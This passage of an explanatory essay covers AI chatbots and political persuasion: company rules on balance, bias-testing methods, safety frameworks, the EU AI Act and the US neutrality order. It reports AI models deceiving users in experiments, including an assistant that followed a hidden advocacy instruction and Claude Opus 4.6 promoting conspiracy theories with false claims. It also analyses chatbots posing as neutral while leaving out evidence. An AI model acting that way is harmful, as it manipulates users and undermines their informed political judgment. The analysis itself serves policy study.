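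In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) applied such rules to politics. It allowed a persuasive speech for a candidate if it was for a broad audience, but barred content designed to manipulate the political views of particular people or demographic groups, such as a letter that plays on a neighbour's insecurities to turn him against the mayor. In another example, a 41-year-old father of two daughters says he may vote for one candidate and asks the model to change his mind. The model should give him general arguments for the rival but decline to tailor them to him. OpenAI explained that otherwise anyone could get tailored propaganda by pretending to be the person they wanted to manipulate.

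This rule restricts one of the less effective ways to persuade people. In the 2025 British experiments, personal data made a model more persuasive, but by much less than an instruction to use facts did. The rule doesn't limit how many facts a speech for a broad audience can contain. It could still matter for a system that has far more information about someone than the researchers' models had, and playing on a neighbour's insecurities is objectionable even if it doesn't persuade them.

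### Who can switch the balance off

Both companies treat political balance as a default that others can change. Anthropic says that operators, the businesses that build products on Claude, may want different behaviour on political topics and that Claude should generally comply, within its other rules. In the 2025 Spec, OpenAI let users and developers choose their preferred viewpoint. It made an exception for ChatGPT, where outside customisation must not introduce biases or omissions that could undermine people's ability to form informed opinions.

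A campaign could therefore set up a chatbot that openly argues for raising the minimum wage without breaking either company's rules about balance. OpenAI's usage policies separately prohibited political campaigning and lobbying, including producing political messages at scale. But that prohibition binds the customer, and it works only if OpenAI notices what the customer is doing.

Covert advocacy fits the rules less well. Anthropic tells Claude never to create a false impression, even through selective emphasis or technically true statements, and bars operators from making it deceive users in ways that could harm them. A chatbot that poses as neutral while leaving out half the research on the minimum wage would seem to break the first rule. But operators are allowed to keep instructions private and restrict what Claude discusses, so Claude would have to recognise when a restriction made its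 answers deceptive.

OpenAI's 2025 text was less restrictive. It barred the model from steering users in pursuit of an agenda "of its own", including by omitting viewpoints, so a developer who supplied the agenda could argue that it was not the model's own. If the developer marked the instruction as confidential, the model was to neither confirm nor deny that it existed. A user who asked whether someone had told the chatbot to support the rise should therefore get a refusal rather than a lie.

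Models also don't always follow the rules. The assistant in the eight-week basic income trial ran partly on Claude and followed its hidden instruction. Claude Opus 4.6 used false claims to promote conspiracy theories when its prompt allowed this. Researchers had good reasons for giving these instructions, but a model usually can't tell whether its instructions come from a researcher or a propagandist.

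*SpecEval* (2025) audited 16 models from six developers. GPT-4.1 followed OpenAI's rules 79% of the time on average, but less often for some of the most important ones, including the rule against political manipulation. Later GPT-5 models scored in the mid-to-high 80s overall on OpenAI's own tests. These overall scores cover topics from privacy to computer code, so they could rise while compliance with the political rules stayed the same. When OpenAI released the 2026 version of its rules, it acknowledged that its models did not yet fully reflect them.

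### Testing with mirror-image requests

To check for a political lean, Anthropic gives a model pairs of requests that differ only in the side they favour. An invented pair might work like this:

1. One prompt asks for a persuasive essay in favour of a $15 federal minimum wage, and the other asks for an essay against it.
2. The model answers the two prompts separately, so it cannot adjust one essay to match the other.
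3. A second model reads both essays and judges whether they show the same depth, quality of evidence and willingness to help.

Suppose the essay in favour has 600 words and cites four studies, while the essay against has 350 words, cites two studies and opens with a warning that many economists disagree. A reader who saw only the second essay might find it fair, but the pair would fail.

Anthropic released this test publicly in November 2025, with prompts covering hundreds of political stances. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher for even-handedness than GPT-5 and Llama 4, and about the same as Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Anthropic deserves some suspicion because it designed a test on which its own model did well, though outsiders can rerun it. Newer models have since replaced all five.

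OpenAI's test varies the tone of the question instead. It has about 500 questions based on American party platforms and cultural controversies, with five political wordings for each topic, according to Briefly's *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users' political views*. An angry user might ask why politicians want to kill small businesses with a higher minimum wage. A biased model might echo the user's angry tone, while an unbiased one would give much the same information it gives someone who asks calmly.

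The same article reports that OpenAI found 30% less bias in its newest GPT-5 models than in earlier ones, and signs of bias in fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses. The second figure depends heavily on what it counts. Most conversations have nothing to do with politics. If ChatGPT's users resemble Claude's, about 5.75% of conversations touch on political or social issues and 0.51% concern elections. If every biased response came from the first group, 0.01% of the total would be about one in 575 of those conversations. If they all came from the second group, it would be about one in 51. (This treats each conversation as one response, so it is only a rough guide.)

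Both tests can miss a partisan model. A score for even-handedness counts how many pairs fail but not which side the failures favour. A model that fails six pairs in 100, three in favour of each side, gets the same score as one whose six failures all favour the left. A model could also write equally good essays for both sides and still choose the same side whenever a user presses it for its own answer.

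The tests assess a model's text, not its effect on people. A grader comparing a model's essays might not notice if those for one side persuaded more people, as the chatbots' liberal arguments did in Chen, Kalla and Le's experiment.

A company normally tests its model with its own settings. A model that passes can still become a partisan advocate once an operator adds an instruction, so buyers and auditors would have to test the finished product.

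### Persuasion in safety frameworks

Companies also publish safety frameworks, which set out the dangerous abilities they test for and what they will do if a model has them. OpenAI's first framework, a draft from December 2023, included persuasion alongside cyberattacks, weapons capable of mass casualties, and autonomy. A model would rate "high" if it could persuade as well as people who change opinion across a whole country, and "critical" if it could convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest. OpenAI said it would not deploy a model that still rated high after safeguards.

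In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the abilities the framework tracks. It said it would handle the risk through the Model Spec, its restrictions on campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. Under the revised framework, a strong result on persuasion could no longer by itself block a release.

There is a reasonable case for this change. The harm from persuasion depends on who uses a model and whom they reach, which a laboratory test doesn't capture, and AI had little visible effect on the 2026 midterms. But the change means relying more on the Model Spec, and a company that stops measuring an ability may not notice when its other safeguards have become inadequate. On the old scale, the results of the contest with debaters and canvassers would have fallen well short of "critical", since about half of the people who initially opposed a policy still did not support it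 afterwards. It would be hard to say whether they reached "high", because no experiment has compared a model with someone who changed the opinion of a country.

Google DeepMind moved in the opposite direction in September 2025, when it added "harmful manipulation" to its Frontier Safety Framework. A model reaches the threshold if someone could misuse it to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, and severe harm would be likely to result. A chatbot that shifts opinion on the minimum wage by a few points would probably fall below it.

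OpenAI had tracked persuasion of any kind, while DeepMind's category covers only manipulation. In the 2026 contest, accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with changes of opinion. A model could therefore argue very effectively for one political side with true claims that a test for manipulation might not count.

### What EU law covers

The EU's AI Act has banned certain manipulative uses of AI since February 2025. For the ban in Article 5 to apply to a partisan advocate, several conditions have to hold together:

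- The system uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
- These techniques materially distort people's behaviour, or aim to, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
- People make a decision that they would not otherwise have made.
- The decision causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

A campaign chatbot that names its sponsor and argues with true facts would not meet the first condition. A covert advocate might meet the first three, particularly if it claimed to be neutral. The last condition, harm, is the main obstacle, because someone who comes to support a minimum wage rise after hearing a slanted case has adopted a lawful opinion that may even benefit her. The Act also covers harm to groups, so a regulator could argue that covert advocacy harms the electorate. The regulator would then have to explain why one lawful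 election result is more harmful than another.

The duty that began on 2 August 2026 is much easier to meet. Article 50 requires companies that provide chatbots to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is already obvious. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr point out that it does not prescribe a particular interface. The duty applies to both open and covert advocates, but a chatbot can say that it is an AI and still hide which side it is working for. In their experiment, telling people that they were dealing with an AI did not measurably reduce persuasion, but disclosing its intent did.

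The Act also treats AI systems intended to influence elections or people's votes as high-risk, which will require their providers to manage risks, keep records and allow for human oversight. These duties had not begun to apply by December 2026. They would fit a chatbot that texts voters on behalf of a candidate. It is harder to tell whether they would cover a general assistant with a hidden slant, because its provider can say it intended the assistant for general uses such as recipes and homework.

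The EU's political advertising regulation, Regulation 2024/900, comes closer to requiring intent disclosure. An advertisement must identify itself as political and name its sponsor. If the sponsor uses personal data to target people, those people must also be told the main criteria and reasoning used to select them. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr state that the regulation does not govern AI chatbots. A campaign's own chatbot might arguably be covered, since the regulation defines political advertising broadly and covers paid messages spread "by any means". An ordinary assistant's answer to a user's question is much harder to fit into that definition.

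Rauchfleisch and Jungherr suggest the regulation as a model for new rules on persuasive AI. For the minimum wage chatbot, this approach would require a notice identifying the campaign, the side it wants argued and the instructions it gave. The notice would address cases where a campaign tells the chatbot to take a side, but it would do little about a lean that came from training data, because there would be no sponsor or instructions to disclose.

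### The US order on ideological neutrality

On 23 July 2025, President Trump signed an order called *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It requires the language models that federal agencies buy to follow two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Developers must not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into a model's answers unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them.

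This wording separates open from covert advocacy more directly than anything in the EU rules. The model could write the best case against a minimum wage rise if a civil servant asked for it. A supplier that secretly instructed the model to argue against every rise would break the rule. An unintended lean might not break it, because the ban on partisan judgments covers only intentional ones. But a lean that distorted facts could conflict with the truth-seeking principle.

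Although the order is worded broadly, it applies only to federal purchases, so it doesn't cover a campaign that texts voters or a chatbot a family uses at home. A company could sell the government a balanced model and offer the public a slanted one. A supplier can meet the transparency part of the neutrality principle by disclosing a model's system prompt, specifications or test results. Those disclosures would help agencies more than voters unless the supplier published them.

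In December 2025, the Office of Management and Budget issued guidance telling agencies to write the principles into their contracts. DiGiuseppe and Robison cite a Reuters report from that month saying that suppliers would have to measure political bias to sell to the government. The order may therefore affect ordinary users indirectly, because a company that develops a bias test for one large customer can use it on all its models. Fortune (2025) noted that Anthropic publicised its work on even-handedness while the administration was intensifying its campaign against "woke AI".

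### Disagreement about what is neutral

Companies and governments can only enforce neutrality if they can define it. In 2025, OpenAI told its model to give each view attention in proportion to its acceptance and the evidence for it. Anthropic aims to treat competing viewpoints "with equal depth", as quoted in Fortune. Suppose 70% of economists who study the subject expect a particular minimum wage rise to cost few jobs. A proportional answer of 1,000 words might give their view 700 words, while an equal one would give it 500. Supporters of the rise could cite OpenAI's standard to call the equal answer biased, and opponents could cite Anthropic's to call the proportional answer biased.

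Values cause a deeper problem because someone has to decide which moral questions are still open, and that decision is partly political. In its 2025 rules, OpenAI told the model to take no position on euthanasia but to say clearly that slavery and genocide are wrong, because they violate fundamental human rights. Few people would object to this, but many people on both sides of the abortion debate also appeal to fundamental rights, opponents to the right to life and supporters to women's rights. OpenAI has conceded that its rule about serving requests from any point on the opinion spectrum "could be interpreted in many different ways".

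The critics come from both parties. Trump and Musk complain of a left-wing slant. DiGiuseppe and Robison point out that prominent Democrats have also questioned models' neutrality, because text written by people can carry their biases about groups such as women and racial minorities. Campaign donations by AI companies and their executives have also inspired "QuitGPT", a movement among left-wing organisers. Neutral answers would not satisfy people who distrust the company itself.

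Rules against disinformation attract the same suspicion. The Media Research Center (2026), a conservative group, objected that Claude's constitution does little to explain how Claude identifies disinformation campaigns or unreliable websites. It also asked Claude whether AI companies should incorporate the First Amendment into their policies, and presented the answer, "not directly", as a possible risk to free speech. The answer is weak evidence, because the First Amendment restricts the government, not private companies, and a chatbot's reply is not company policy. It is still fair to ask who decides which websites are reliable, since that choice affects what evidence users see.

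A government that enforces neutrality can also favour its own side. The US order names diversity, equity and inclusion as its example of ideological dogma and gives no example from the right. An agency that decides a supplier has broken the rules can cancel the contract and charge the supplier for removing the model. A company that wants to keep the contract may have its model avoid answers that annoy the current administration, then change the model's answers after the next election. China goes further and requires AI-generated content to uphold "core socialist values".

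### Free speech and open models

In the United States, a law requiring every chatbot to be politically neutral would probably fail in court. The First Amendment protects one-sided political argument by people and companies, even when it leaves out the other side's evidence. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case about social media, the Supreme Court said that the government may not interfere with private speakers' editorial choices just to create a better balance of views.

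It is less clear whether a chatbot's answers count as anyone's speech. In May 2025, a federal judge in a lawsuit against Character.AI declined to rule at that early stage that its chatbot's output was speech. A campaign that writes a system prompt and approves the arguments has a stronger claim to protection than a company whose model develops a slant by accident. If courts agreed, deliberate advocacy would be harder to restrict than accidental slant.

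Disclosure laws are more likely to survive in court. In *Citizens United* (2010), the Supreme Court struck down limits on corporate spending in elections but upheld requirements that political advertisements say who paid for them. A rule requiring a campaign's chatbot to name its sponsor and its side would resemble those requirements. But in *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), the Court protected a woman's right to hand out anonymous leaflets about a school tax, so a rule that also covered private individuals would be open to challenge.

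Open-weight models make company rules hard to enforce. Someone who downloads a model can write any system prompt, train away its restraint and ignore the developer's usage policy. With a reward model, even a small open model can rival a much larger commercial one. Strict rules at the main companies could push dishonest campaigns towards open models while honest campaigns lose access to the best systems.

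The law can cover AI systems that company policies can't. The AI Act generally exempts free and open-source systems, but its ban on manipulation and its duty to identify chatbots still apply to them. However, regulators can fine an established company far more easily than an anonymous group running a downloaded model on rented computers abroad.
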